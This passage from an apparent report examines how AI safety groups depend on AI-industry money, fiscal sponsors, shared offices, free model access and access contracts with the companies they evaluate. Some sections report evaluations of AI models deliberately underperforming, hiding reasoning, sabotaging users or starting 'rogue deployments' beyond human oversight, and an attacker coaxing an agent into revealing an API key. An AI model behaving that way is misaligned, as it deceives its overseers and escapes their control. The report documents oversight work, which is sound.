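| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $74B on November 23 | Shares already in the fund | Anthropic |
| Anthropic employees | Unknown total | Irrevocable once given | Employees, often with advisers |
| OpenAI Foundation | $130B to $220B | Already owns the shares | The foundation |
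| Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake | Billions | Already in a nonprofit | An unnamed nonprofit |

These figures measure wealth that donors may spend over decades, and most of it could easily go to other causes, so their total should not be treated as a budget for AI safety. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, projected in September that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy for all causes, which he compared to four or five Gates Foundations. Stan notes that the projection comes from Coefficient's own modeling and assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had earlier reached a similar figure, at least $37 billion a year, with what Pollard calls napkin math.

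If 5% of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would gain $2 billion a year. That is slightly more than the eleven grantmakers in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* expect to give in 2026. But poverty and animal welfare charities are preparing for the same donors, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that at least one Anthropic co-founder will give to a children's savings program. Even a small change in donors' preferences could greatly affect the field's funding.

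### When share prices fall

Suppose a safety organization has an income of $10 million a year, of which 60 percent comes from people whose wealth is in AI shares. Suppose also that their giving rises and falls in proportion to the value of those shares. If the shares halve, the $6 million becomes $3 million, and total income falls to $7 million:

0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, or a fall of 30 percent

Every organization with the same mix of donors loses 30 percent in the same year. Losing one ordinary donor is easier to survive, because the other donors can still give as much as before.

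The effective number of funders doesn't reflect this danger. A hundred Anthropic employees who each give the same amount count as a hundred effective funders, the maximum for a group that size, even though one bad quarter at Anthropic could reduce all their gifts. Measuring common-cause failure properly would require grouping donors by the source of their wealth as well as by name. The company match could increase the losses, because if an early hire withholds one share, charities may lose as many as four.

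Stan argues that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations," meaning that its budget depends on those valuations as a financial contract depends on a share price. The direction is right, but giving seldom follows prices as closely as it does in the example. Meta's share price roughly halved between June 2021 and June 2022, yet ProPublica's figures show that Good Ventures' charitable payments rose from $168 million to $344 million, and were $338 million the year after.

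Good Ventures could do this because its net assets covered about eleven years of payments and included more than Meta shares. A young employee with most of their savings in one company may react very differently. Multi-year grants also delay the effects of a crash, since an organization that has just received three years of money may not feel them until it seeks renewal. Some costs would fall along with the shares too. METR, for example, could probably hire for less if AI companies cut pay or laid people off.

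Still, if AI shares fell, companies short of money could be tempted to spend less on safety and release models sooner, just as the organizations watching them were cutting staff.

Epoch AI is also exposed because it has invested reserves in AI stocks. There is a reasonable case for this, since researchers and computing may cost more if AI advances quickly, and the investments would help pay for them. But an organization normally keeps reserves for years when donations fall, and these reserves would probably lose value at the same time as the donors' wealth. Owning shares in the industry it measures also creates a conflict of interest, though a broad set of AI stocks would give Epoch less reason to favor any one company.

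### Whether this wealth favors friendly work

Some people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good, worry that these donations could unintentionally weaken oversight. The movement made AI safety one of its main causes, which led some members to join AI companies. Several of those companies became very valuable, and these members can now donate to the organizations that oversee their employers, often with advice from friends and former colleagues.

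Donors can affect AI safety organizations without demanding favorable reports. People tend to fund work that makes sense to them, and someone who chose to work at Anthropic probably thinks that careful companies should build advanced AI. Research that makes models safer, or tests that help a company decide when to release one, fits that belief, but a campaign to stop the company from building more powerful models does not. After some years, the research and testing organizations could be large and the campaign groups small, even if every donor acted sincerely.

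Critics compare this to a drug company that pays for the institute evaluating its drugs. The drugs may work and the researchers may be honest, but the institute would risk its funding by concluding that the drugs don't work. The comparison fits the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's own fund much better than it fits employee donors, since thousands of employees do not decide together.

The most obvious reply is that AI donors disagree with one another. Moskovitz, whose wealth supports more AI safety work than anyone else's, wants Anthropic to slow down. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September over safety concerns, spoke at a protest of more than 100 people outside its headquarters on the day it went public. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community."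 These examples show that shares and past salaries do not always keep people from criticizing AI companies, but they don't show where most employees will donate.

Defenders also suggest that some employees may fund their employer's critics, as some pharmaceutical workers do. Individuals are freer than large foundations to pay for political work. Good Ventures, as a private foundation, cannot fund election campaigns and faces strict limits on lobbying, while an employee can give personally to a lobbying group. It is unknown whether many Anthropic employees will do so. Money they give through a donor-advised fund cannot support campaigns either.

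Other money is scarce, so an organization that refuses AI wealth may do less, and the company it would have examined loses a critic. This is a good reason for a small group to accept a gift. But the gift still carries a risk, because a group with no alternative would find it hardest to offend the donor.

If one version of this worry is right, then over the next five years wealth from Anthropic shares should supply more than about 40 percent of nonprofit AI safety funding, and organizations that have called for binding limits on AI companies should grow more slowly than the rest. METR should also grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it finds government or other non-industry money. METR raised $71 million in commitments over six months while refusing gifts from AI company employees, so an evaluator can raise large sums without them. But this fits the exception for non-industry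 money, and most of the new Anthropic wealth has not yet reached anyone.

### Rules about donors

When METR went from limiting gifts by AI company employees to refusing them, it also became less exposed to share prices. The old limit allowed these gifts to make up half of METR's funding, so a halving of AI share prices could have cut its income by a quarter if giving had followed share prices. The new rule is easier to check, since nobody has to decide who counts as a senior decision-maker or recalculate a percentage after each gift. But it excludes donors who understand METR's work unusually well, just as many of them are about to become rich.

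A rule about employment can't exclude all money that depends on AI share prices. An early investor such as Tallinn isn't covered because he is not an employee, though he may have far more at stake in Anthropic than a new engineer does. An employee's gift may also arrive through a pooled fund, mixed with other people's money and under the fund's name. METR could extend its rule to large shareholders and ask the funds that support it to exclude gifts from AI company employees. It would then have to decide whether to give up SFF's support. It would also have to decide how many AI shares an ordinary donor may own before their money counts as industry money, since almost anyone with a pension invested in American stocks owns some.

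## Fiscal sponsors, shared staff and shared offices

Many AI safety groups began inside another charity, which employed their staff and owned their funds, and some still work in an office run by another organization. If the host charity gets into trouble, a group may be unable to pay salaries even though its donors have paid in full, and rules about donors don't cover this risk.

### How fiscal sponsorship works

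Suppose a foundation wants to give $1 million to three researchers who have no charity of their own. Some foundations and donor-advised funds give only to public charities, and setting up a charity takes time and money. The researchers therefore sign an agreement with a fiscal sponsor, and the foundation pays the sponsor.

In comprehensive sponsorship, also called Model A, the project becomes legally part of the sponsor. According to its *FAQs*, Ashgro, a sponsor that specializes in AI safety, employs the project leader and handles the accounting, taxes and legal compliance. It typically charges 5 to 10 percent of a project's revenue, depending on the project's size, number of employees and complexity, which would be $50,000 to $100,000 on $1 million in revenue. The leader can check the remaining balance online.

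The researchers still run the project day to day, but the sponsor has final control of the money and is responsible for the project's debts. Because the project is not a separate legal entity, the sponsor signs its contracts and, unless the agreement says otherwise, usually owns what it produces.

In the other common form, Model C, the researchers have their own legal entity. The sponsor receives the donation, checks that the work is charitable, and passes the money on as a grant. The researchers hire their own staff, sign their own contracts and usually own their work. A lawsuit against the sponsor doesn't automatically reach them, but they can still lose any money the sponsor hasn't yet passed on.

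A project that leaves a Model A sponsor has to move its staff, contracts and money to a new legal entity, which is easiest if that entity is also a charity. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports research on catastrophic risks, sponsored the training program MATS until MATS became an independent charity in 2024. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists a $1,000 payment from BERI on January 29 of that year, which may have been a test of the transfer, then $499,000 four days later and another $1 million by June. MATS records these payments as donations, though BERI could have been handing over money it already held for the program.

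Leaving a sponsor to become a private company is harder, because a charity can't give its property to one. When Apollo Research left its sponsor, it hired a valuation firm to price the intellectual property it wanted, then bought that property from its old nonprofit. The money left in the nonprofit has to serve its mission, for example by supporting research on scheming.

### Who has hosted whom

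Effective Ventures, a pair of linked charities in the US and UK, was once the most important host. In 2023 its projects included the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research group, and BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety. It also hosted two grantmakers, Longview Philanthropy and EA Funds, which were therefore part of the same legal body as groups that might apply to them for money.

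| Host | Project | Dates and status |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures | Centre for the Governance of AI, BlueDot Impact | Hosted in 2023, now independent |
| BERI | MATS | Hosted until 2024, now an independent charity |
| Rethink Priorities | Apollo Research | Hosted from 2023, a for-profit company since January 2026 |
| Rethink Priorities | Epoch AI | Formerly hosted, now independent |
| Alignment Research Center | METR | Part of the center until December 2023, now independent |
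| Redwood Research | Constellation | Hosted in 2023, now an independent charity |
| Center for Applied Rationality | Lightcone | Hosted in 2023 |

Rethink Priorities is a research organization that also runs a sponsorship service. The Center for Applied Rationality teaches workshops on reasoning, and Lightcone runs the forum LessWrong. METR was a team inside the Alignment Research Center, but its legal position was much the same as that of a sponsored outside project.

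Effective Ventures decided to spin off its projects after the collapse of FTX led to a regulator's inquiry and a costly settlement. Apollo left its sponsor because it expected demand for its work to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply, and it wanted investors to pay for a line of monitoring products.

Fees also give a successful project a reason to leave its sponsor, because a percentage fee gets harder to justify as the project grows. MATS lists about $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025. At Ashgro's rates, a sponsor would have charged between $1 million and $2.1 million on that income, enough to pay for a large administrative staff. BERI's terms may have been cheaper, and large projects can often negotiate lower fees.

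Leaving a sponsor does not broaden a project's funding. About 96 percent of those donations to MATS came from Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures. Some of the Coefficient money and a smaller grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund reached MATS through the same intermediary, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A problem at the foundation could delay grants from both funders, though a large foundation with many donors is less likely to fail than a small sponsor.

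The best-known evaluators have thus mostly left their hosts, and the groups that still need one tend to be new or small. Ashgro's projects include AISafety.info, an online guide to AI safety. Ashgro also hosts Apart Research, which organizes short research competitions, according to Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research*. Convergence Analysis, a research nonprofit, hosts a handful of outside teams. Its past and present projects include Modeling Cooperation and Technologies for Pandemic Defense. *Founder Toolkit*, a directory for people starting AI safety organizations, also lists SparkWell, which temporarily hosts projects preparing to become independent.

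If one of these sponsors closed, most testing of frontier models would probably continue. The closure would harm small projects, including some that might have become evaluators a few years later.

### One legal body, many projects

A sponsor can keep separate accounts for every project and still legally be one organization, so anyone who sues over one project's conduct sues the sponsor. If a bank freezes the sponsor's account, payroll stops even for projects uninvolved in the problem. A regulator that opens an inquiry may ask for records from every project.

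Sponsors therefore have good reason to be careful about what their projects do and say. After FTX collapsed, the board of Effective Ventures stopped a fundraising drive by Giving What We Can, a project that asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. Luke Freeman, who ran the project, said the board was following a conservative rule and had no time to consider exceptions. Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, has reported that Effective Ventures told the philosopher William MacAskill not to publish his reflections on FTX.

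Stopping the drive was a reasonable precaution, and a lawyer might well have given an independent charity the same advice about publishing. But an independent charity can take a risk that threatens only itself, while a hosted project has to ask its sponsor, which must consider every other project it hosts. The negotiation can take so long that people give up, even when the sponsor would have agreed.

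The same problem could affect a small group that wanted to criticize an AI company. Its sponsor might agree with the criticism but worry that a lawsuit could take money from the sponsor's other projects. There is no documented case of an AI safety sponsor blocking such criticism, but the projects best able to describe one would need their sponsor's goodwill to keep operating.

Projects under the same fiscal sponsor can also share a limit on lobbying. Ashgro can't support candidates for office, and it can devote only limited effort to influencing legislation, which may include publishing a paper that supports a particular AI safety bill. American law applies the lobbying limit to the charity as a whole, so one project's campaign could use up an allowance that other projects had counted on. In Model C, a project with the right legal form could raise other money for lobbying and spend it through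 its own entity.

### When a sponsor runs out of money

The International Humanities Center, a fiscal sponsor based in California, went out of business around the start of 2012. It had managed money for about 200 groups, many of them small activist organizations, and most of that money was gone, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Vanishing Act* (2012). One client, the Election Defense Alliance, told its supporters that it had lost all its funds. Another was a biological research station in Panama, whose director had chosen the center for its experience with projects abroad, according to the article's fuller version. By May, the FBI and the California attorney general's office were looking into what had happened, Nonprofit Quarterly (2012) reported.

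The magazine had by then identified several hundred thousand dollars in missing funds. That averages only a few thousand dollars for each of the 200 groups, although the losses were surely uneven. A single AI safety project with a $1 million grant could have more at stake than all of those groups together. It might also recover faster if a wealthy donor were willing to replace the lost money.

In a more recent and less sudden failure, the Federation of Neighborhood Centers in Philadelphia announced in November 2025 that it would end its sponsorship program on December 31. Hosted groups had been reporting overdue invoices, payroll problems and patchy communication for some time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). One leader had to start emergency fundraisers because the federation would not let her use money she had already raised. The federation said the work had often been "beyond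 our capacity." It lost more than $400,000, and Ones Up, a hosted career development program, had to shut down, according to WHYY's *‘We have to save ourselves’*.

These cases show how a sponsor's collapse spreads, but not how often sponsors collapse, and neither sponsor worked in AI safety. The Philadelphia case is probably the more useful warning for a small field, because a sponsor can fail its projects without any theft, just by taking on more work than its staff can manage.

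### Shared staff

An organization can also share administrators without giving up its legal independence. Suppose it needs 2,000 hours of administrative work a year, about one full-time job. It could hire one person to do everything, or buy 500 hours each from specialists in compliance, finance, human resources and recruiting. Few people are good at all four, so the specialists may well do better work for the same money. The bookkeeping company Jitasa, for example, serves more than 1,500 small nonprofits, including several connected with effective altruism.

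Bookkeeping and payroll companies differ from sponsors mainly in that they don't own their clients' money. If a bookkeeper closes, its clients will have to find another and may file their accounts late, but they can still use their bank accounts. An interruption to payroll is more urgent because staff notice within weeks. Even then, an organization with its own money can usually switch to another company, while a project whose sponsor has failed may have no money left.

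Sponsors often provide both services. Ashgro handles grants, expenses and human resources for its projects as well as their accounts, so the projects rely on the same few administrators for nearly all their administration. But sharing can also remove a point of failure. A three-person project that does its own payroll may depend entirely on the one person who knows how to do it. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a small forecasting and estimation group, already had its own legal structure when it chose Rethink Priorities as its sponsor. It didn't want to hire its own administrator, and if its contact at Rethink Priorities left, the sponsor would find a replacement.

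The other major advantage of sponsorship is that a new group can start work quickly under an existing charity, while the money and people are available. It can then leave once it is large enough to manage alone, as MATS and Apollo did. Sponsorship looks much less attractive as a permanent arrangement for large organizations, which pay high fees and put one another at risk.

### Constellation and London's shared office

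Constellation runs a research center in Berkeley that, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 406*, hosts much of the San Francisco Bay Area's AI safety community. Its job advertisement for a *Site Operations Lead* describes a workspace on five floors of a downtown office building, and its advertisement for a *Program Coordinator (UX)* puts attendance at over 200 people a week, from dozens of nonprofit, academic, industry and government organizations.

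*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that it works at Constellation, "which hosts some AI lab staff," and that some of its employees have strong social ties to AI company staff. METR's team already used the office when it was part of the Alignment Research Center, so it did not have to find its own. Constellation also supports the Anthropic Fellows Program and the OpenAI Fellowship, so it works with two of the companies that METR evaluates.

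Much of Constellation's money has come from Coefficient Giving, mostly when it was called Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy recommended $3 million for the office in June 2023, when about 20 organizations used it and some of Open Philanthropy's staff worked there. Good Ventures' *Constellation — Programmatic Activities and Operating Expenses* records another $16.75 million in June 2024, and Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — General Support* records a further $3.2 million. Constellation's interim chief executive used to work at Coefficient.

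METR therefore works in an office that Coefficient has helped pay for. If METR pays full rent, it benefits little from that funding. If the rent is subsidized, METR receives some indirect help from Coefficient, which doesn't appear on its donor list.

Constellation may also explain part of the fall in Redwood Research's revenue and spending between 2023 and 2024. The office was a Redwood project in 2023, and by early that year about a third of the roughly $21 million Redwood had received was for running it. The 2024 grants for the office went to Constellation, by then a separate charity, so Redwood's research may have shrunk much less than its tax filings suggest.

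London has a similar office, the London Initiative for Safe AI, which opened in 2023. Its early occupants included Apollo Research, BlueDot Impact and the London program of MATS. Each had a different fiscal sponsor at the time, so a list of sponsors would not have shown that they shared an office.

Sharing a building with AI company staff creates practical risks for an evaluator that knows about unreleased models. Constellation's public descriptions of its office don't explain how it keeps evaluators' work separate from that of the companies they test. In its own policy, METR warns staff about poor soundproofing and about calendar entries that appear on the displays outside meeting rooms. New employees practice answering awkward questions in mock conversations, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses. These measures protect companies' secrets, but they can't prevent METR's staff from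 coming to like the people whose work they review.

Conversation also makes the office valuable. Constellation's *Network & Research* claims that some papers exist only because their authors met there. It quotes Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, who says conversations there played an essential part in forming his views on AI threats and research priorities. The forum writer aog offers an explanation in *aog's Shortform*: people in a close intellectual "scene" can develop ideas that would seem odd to outsiders. aog names a cluster of Constellation, Redwood, METR and Anthropic as one such scene.

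According to the donation page *Constellation Institute, Inc*, many researchers say that collaboration at Constellation has improved their work or even changed its direction. The claim is plausible, though Constellation has an interest in advertising its successes. But if dozens of organizations develop their ideas together, they may also overlook the same problems, and their agreement is then weaker evidence than if they had worked apart.

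The shared office is easier to replace than a fiscal sponsor, since tenants could work from home for a while and rent space elsewhere. METR could leave Constellation to reduce its everyday contact with AI company staff, but it would lose some useful conversations. Leaving would also create less distance than it once would have, because a METR team began to receive employee-like access at Anthropic in October 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

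## Computing power and free model use

Many of the experiments that safety organizations run need a model that only one company can supply, which makes model access harder to replace than office space usually is. AI companies often provide this access for free, so they are suppliers to the organizations that check their work. Some of these organizations accept free access but refuse the companies' money.

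### What the research needs

Most researchers use a company's models through its API, an interface that lets their own software send text to a model and receive its reply. Long tests use many tokens and can be expensive. If an evaluator gave an AI agent 200 tasks, repeated each one ten times, and the agent used two million tokens per attempt, the test would use 4 billion tokens. At $10 per million tokens, that would cost $40,000, and comparing five models would cost $200,000.

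An API is enough to study how a model behaves, such as whether it can finish a long task or refuses a dangerous request. Researchers who want to examine a model's internal calculations, or retrain it and see what changes, usually need an open-weight model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it works, so anyone can download and run it.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills about 1,000 gigabytes, so running it takes at least thirteen 80-gigabyte processors just to hold the weights. If each processor rents for $2.50 an hour, thirteen cost $23,400 for a 30-day month. Experiments that train large models from scratch cost far more, and small groups can often attempt them only on government or university machines. Policy research needs very little computing.

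### Who supplies it

METR says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it model access and tokens, but it doesn't publish how much this support is worth. MATS and Epoch AI publish figures for some of the support they receive.

| Recipient | Support | Supplier | Stated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | ChatGPT Pro and Codex access, March 2026 | OpenAI | $120,000 |
| MATS | Gemini academic award, November 2025 | Google | $100,000 |
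| MATS | Research grants, November 2025 | Thinking Machines | Not stated |
| MATS | API credits, late 2024 | Anthropic | $35,000 |
| Epoch AI | Compute budget, July 2026 | Coefficient Giving | $600,000 |

The gifts to MATS are small compared with its other income. Google's award was worth about half a percent of the cash donations MATS received in 2025, so MATS could easily pay for similar access if Google stopped. Epoch AI has money to buy its computing, which makes it less reliant on gifts from companies but slightly more reliant on Coefficient, already its dominant donor. Its spending on closed models, which are available only through their developers, still goes to companies whose models it measures.

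Outside researchers can also apply to Anthropic and OpenAI for API credits. Credits may be harder to get for a new benchmark (a test used to compare models). Hacker News user ofirpress said that AI companies usually give them only to popular benchmarks.

Some computing comes from nonprofits and governments. The Center for AI Safety has run a computing cluster that outside safety researchers can use for free. The UK's AI Security Institute can use Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Bristol. In the United States, the National Science Foundation's pilot for a national AI research resource gives academics time on public machines. But these sources aren't fully separate from industry. The American pilot also passes on contributions from companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and Amazon has given cloud credits to the UK institute's fund for outside alignment research.

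Researchers who rent processors often rent them from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Google develops its own frontier models. A group could avoid every AI company's API and still pay a company that owns part of one. This probably gives the cloud company little influence, because a small nonprofit is an insignificant customer and can move to a smaller provider. The dependence matters more when the cloud company donates the computing power, since the group may not be able to afford a replacement.

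### The theft of METR's key

An API key works like a password and identifies the account to charge. In March 2026 attackers stole one of METR's keys and used it for three weeks. The stolen usage would have cost about $600,000, but the model's developer had given METR the credits for free, according to METR (2026).

A METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The app that controlled them was "vibe-coded," meaning an AI had written most of it. A flaw silently turned off the app's Google login and left it open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the app, asked one of the agents for the key, and set up a way to get back into the server.

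METR was slow to notice partly because its own work uses so many tokens, and tests of unreleased models produce many strange error messages. Its usage dashboard also left out some of the relevant data. Because METR wasn't paying, it had no bill to limit its spending, and it couldn't set a cap on that kind of key. It has since added spending alerts where it can.

The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers saw no sensitive information. A second group of hackers, who may have wanted access to frontier models, probed its systems in May. METR shut down nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. Evaluators are attractive targets because they hold keys to several companies' models, sometimes with the safeguards switched off. If hackers stole one of those keys, several companies might cut off the evaluator at the same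 time, and perhaps become more cautious about other evaluators.

### Whether free tokens are as good as cash

METR takes no money from AI companies, but a skeptic could argue that free tokens amount to funding. If an evaluator would otherwise have bought $2 million of tokens, getting them free leaves it $2 million more for salaries, and losing them would hurt as much as losing a $2 million grant.

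One reply is that an evaluator can't pay staff in tokens or save them for a year when donations fall. It also has to use a product to test it, and if it paid full price, its donors' money would go to the company being tested. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing nonprofit, buys what it tests in ordinary shops so that manufacturers can't send it specially chosen samples. An evaluator can do the same with a released model, but not with an unreleased one. Paying through an ordinary account would also help with a worry raised in the Hacker News discussion, that a company could recognize an evaluator's key and treat its requests differently.

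How closely free tokens resemble a cash donation depends on what METR uses them for. When METR tests a company's own model, free tokens are mostly a practical condition of the test. But METR also uses them for general research and engineering. If a free model helps write METR's software, the company is covering an ordinary business expense, and the tokens are nearly equivalent to cash. In *Quick takes*, Barnes listed free access among METR's conflicting incentives and noted that several companies provide it for research even when METR isn't evaluating anything for them.

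The theft gives a rough idea of how much METR's free credits are worth. The thieves used about $200,000 of credits a week, and METR at first mistook this for its own work. If METR normally used free credits at that rate, they would be worth about $10.4 million a year, though the true figure could be much lower because METR's monitoring was poor. METR could probably cover even the higher amount from its recent $71 million in commitments, but it would have to hire fewer people. Donations could not replace a company's permission to use its models.

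### Suspended accounts, retired models and outages

There is no well-documented case of an AI company cancelling an evaluator's credits because of an unwelcome result. But companies do cut off customers for other reasons. In August 2025 Anthropic ended OpenAI's API access, saying that OpenAI had broken its terms of service. Anthropic chose to make an exception for benchmarking and safety evaluations, for which it said it would still allow access.

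Safety researchers are more likely than most customers to break an AI company's terms, because someone testing whether a model will help with a cyberattack sends much the same requests as an attacker. An automated system may suspend both accounts. A well-known evaluator can call someone at the company to restore its account, but a graduate student may have to abandon the project. In 2024 a large group of researchers asked AI companies for a "safe harbor," a promise not to suspend or sue people who study their models in good faith.

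A company can also retire a model, and then nobody outside the company can repeat experiments on it. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users a few days' notice that it was withdrawing Codex, a code-writing model that about a hundred academic papers had used. After complaints, it kept Codex available through its researcher access program. This saved much of the work, but users now needed OpenAI's approval for a model that had been available to anyone.

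Cloud outages are usually less serious. A fault at Amazon's Virginia data centers disrupted thousands of websites and apps in October 2025, but most recovered within a day. Researchers can normally wait that long, but SecureBio had one week with early versions of GPT-5.5, so a day-long outage would have taken up a seventh of its testing time.

### The 2026 export controls

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was available to the general public and Mythos 5 only to approved organizations. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate users by nationality, so it disabled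 both models for every customer, though its other models kept working.

Export controls usually apply to goods, software or technical information that leaves the country or reaches a foreigner. In this case the Commerce Department treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had issued three advisory opinions since 2009 saying that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the claim of authority novel and notes that one Anthropic customer sued over it. The order followed an American company's warning about the bypass. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company was Amazon, a shareholder in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers.

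Foreign evaluators almost certainly lost ordinary access to both models. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but the British government asked for an exemption and didn't get one. A source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance," according to Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*. It is unclear whether the institute had a separate arrangement that survived the order. Some of the roughly 200 organizations using an earlier version, Mythos Preview, kept their access, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. Two that confirmed this, Cisco and Dragos, are American companies. The EU's cybersecurity agency was refused entry to the group even though Anthropic had invited it, according to Outlook Business.

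Even without the general shutdown, the ban would also have affected American evaluators. It covered foreign employees of American companies (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026), so an evaluator in Berkeley would have had to keep its foreign staff from using the models. On June 26 the government let certain trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access on July 1.

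An interruption of less than three weeks probably did little lasting damage to research. But it was a common-cause failure, because one letter cut off evaluators in many countries at once, regardless of who funded them. The US government has since also restricted access without an export order. In September the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with British testers until American officials had reviewed them, according to a Politico report described in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

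### How far open-weight models can substitute

Once researchers have downloaded an open-weight model, no government or company can recall it. Researchers can keep the same version for years, repeat one another's experiments exactly, and test dangerous requests without risking the suspension of their accounts. METR tests DeepSeek and Qwen models. It also runs AI Cohort, a service that gives people free use of an open-weight model in exchange for data about their interactions with it, according to METR's *Privacy Notice*.

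The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. This delay hardly matters for much research, because researchers don't need the newest system to develop a technique for detecting deception inside a model or limiting what an untrustworthy agent can do, though someone should eventually check that the technique still works there. The delay matters much more for an evaluator trying to find out whether AI has just gained a dangerous ability, because an open-weight model may not show it until closed models have had it for months.

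Testing an open-weight model such as DeepSeek, however good it is, can't show whether Claude schemes against its users or whether OpenAI's biological filters work, because those depend on how each company trained and protected its own product. Open-weight models can replace much of the free access that METR uses for general research, but very little of the access it needs to evaluate a particular company's products.

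Researchers also cannot count on getting new open-weight models. A developer can keep its next model closed, leaving researchers with one that grows out of date. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and the US has reportedly considered restricting Americans' access to them. University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) warns that if the US asked its allies to do the same, the US government would control both their main supply of AI and their fallback. British researchers could still run the copies they had if their government allowed it, but they might have no legal way to get newer models.

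## Contracts between AI companies and their evaluators

Before an evaluator can test an unreleased model, it has to sign an access agreement with the company that built it, setting what the evaluator may see and publish. Many agreements give the company a redaction right, the power to remove information from the evaluator's report. Some also give it a veto, the power to block the report altogether. Redaction can have nearly the same effect as a veto, because removing enough evidence leaves readers with a conclusion they can't check. A company that can end the evaluation partway through may not need either power to limit what the evaluator reports.

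METR's agreements are the easiest to follow over time because it describes their terms in many of its reports. The terms have improved considerably since 2023, although the companies still decide how much METR sees.

### METR's agreements from 2023 to May 2026

In early 2023 METR, then a team inside the Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under nondisclosure agreements. Beth Barnes, who led the team, later wrote that these were informal pilots and should not be called audits. METR had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found, and neither company had formally agreed to consider the findings before releasing its model. OpenAI did not let METR retrain GPT-4 or test the final version, so METR could have missed abilities that the released model had. Barnes also worried about safety-washing, in which an evaluator's name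 makes a company look better supervised than it is. Some people apparently thought that METR oversaw all the labs and would speak up if it found anything alarming.

By 2025 METR could ask a company how it had made a model. When it tested GPT-5 that year, it looked for signs in the model's written reasoning that the model was deliberately underperforming. That check is unreliable if the developer has trained the model to make its reasoning look innocent, and only the developer knows whether it has. METR therefore gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions. The answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). In exchange, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication, as METR disclosed.

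METR's work for Anthropic began to change that autumn, when METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its own models were very unlikely to sabotage the people using them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see material withheld from the public. Anthropic again shared an unredacted report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6 and covers both the argument and the redactions for the public version.

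A reviewer who has read the missing passages can at least tell the public whether they matter. But METR had to accept many of Anthropic's answers without verifying them, and it warned that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

The reviews could still be blunt. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's case that its models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR thought was too small and too coarse to show much about the overall risk. Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a "no" when it summarized the survey. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of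 the model.

Anthropic planned to revise its report in response. METR published one review of the original version and another that anticipated the changes, and it recommended that readers use the first. This kept the criticism on record. A single updated review might have made Anthropic's original report look better than it was. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR far more access than before, so the criticism did not end the relationship.

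### The Frontier Risk Report

From February 16 to March 16, 2026, METR studied how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared private information about how it used and monitored its agents. METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public report. The companies chose which non-public facts METR could disclose in the public report. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments," in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very robust against the companies' defenses.

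METR sent each company a draft a week before publication, as notice, not for approval, and made small edits for accuracy or to add information. But until a company approved the release of its information, it could leave the project without METR telling anyone.

If companies can leave a study silently, their departures could distort the results without readers knowing. Suppose six companies join and two leave after reading worrying private reports. The public report would list the remaining four and look complete. METR has not suggested that anything like this happened, and four of the largest developers stayed to the end.

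The companies could also redact or anonymize their own non-public information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so several interesting details that supported its main claims were left out without any note. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, which is understandable if it wanted them to participate again. But a joint study is one of the few chances to compare companies using the same kind of private evidence, and a regulator or customer would want to know which one had the weakest defenses.

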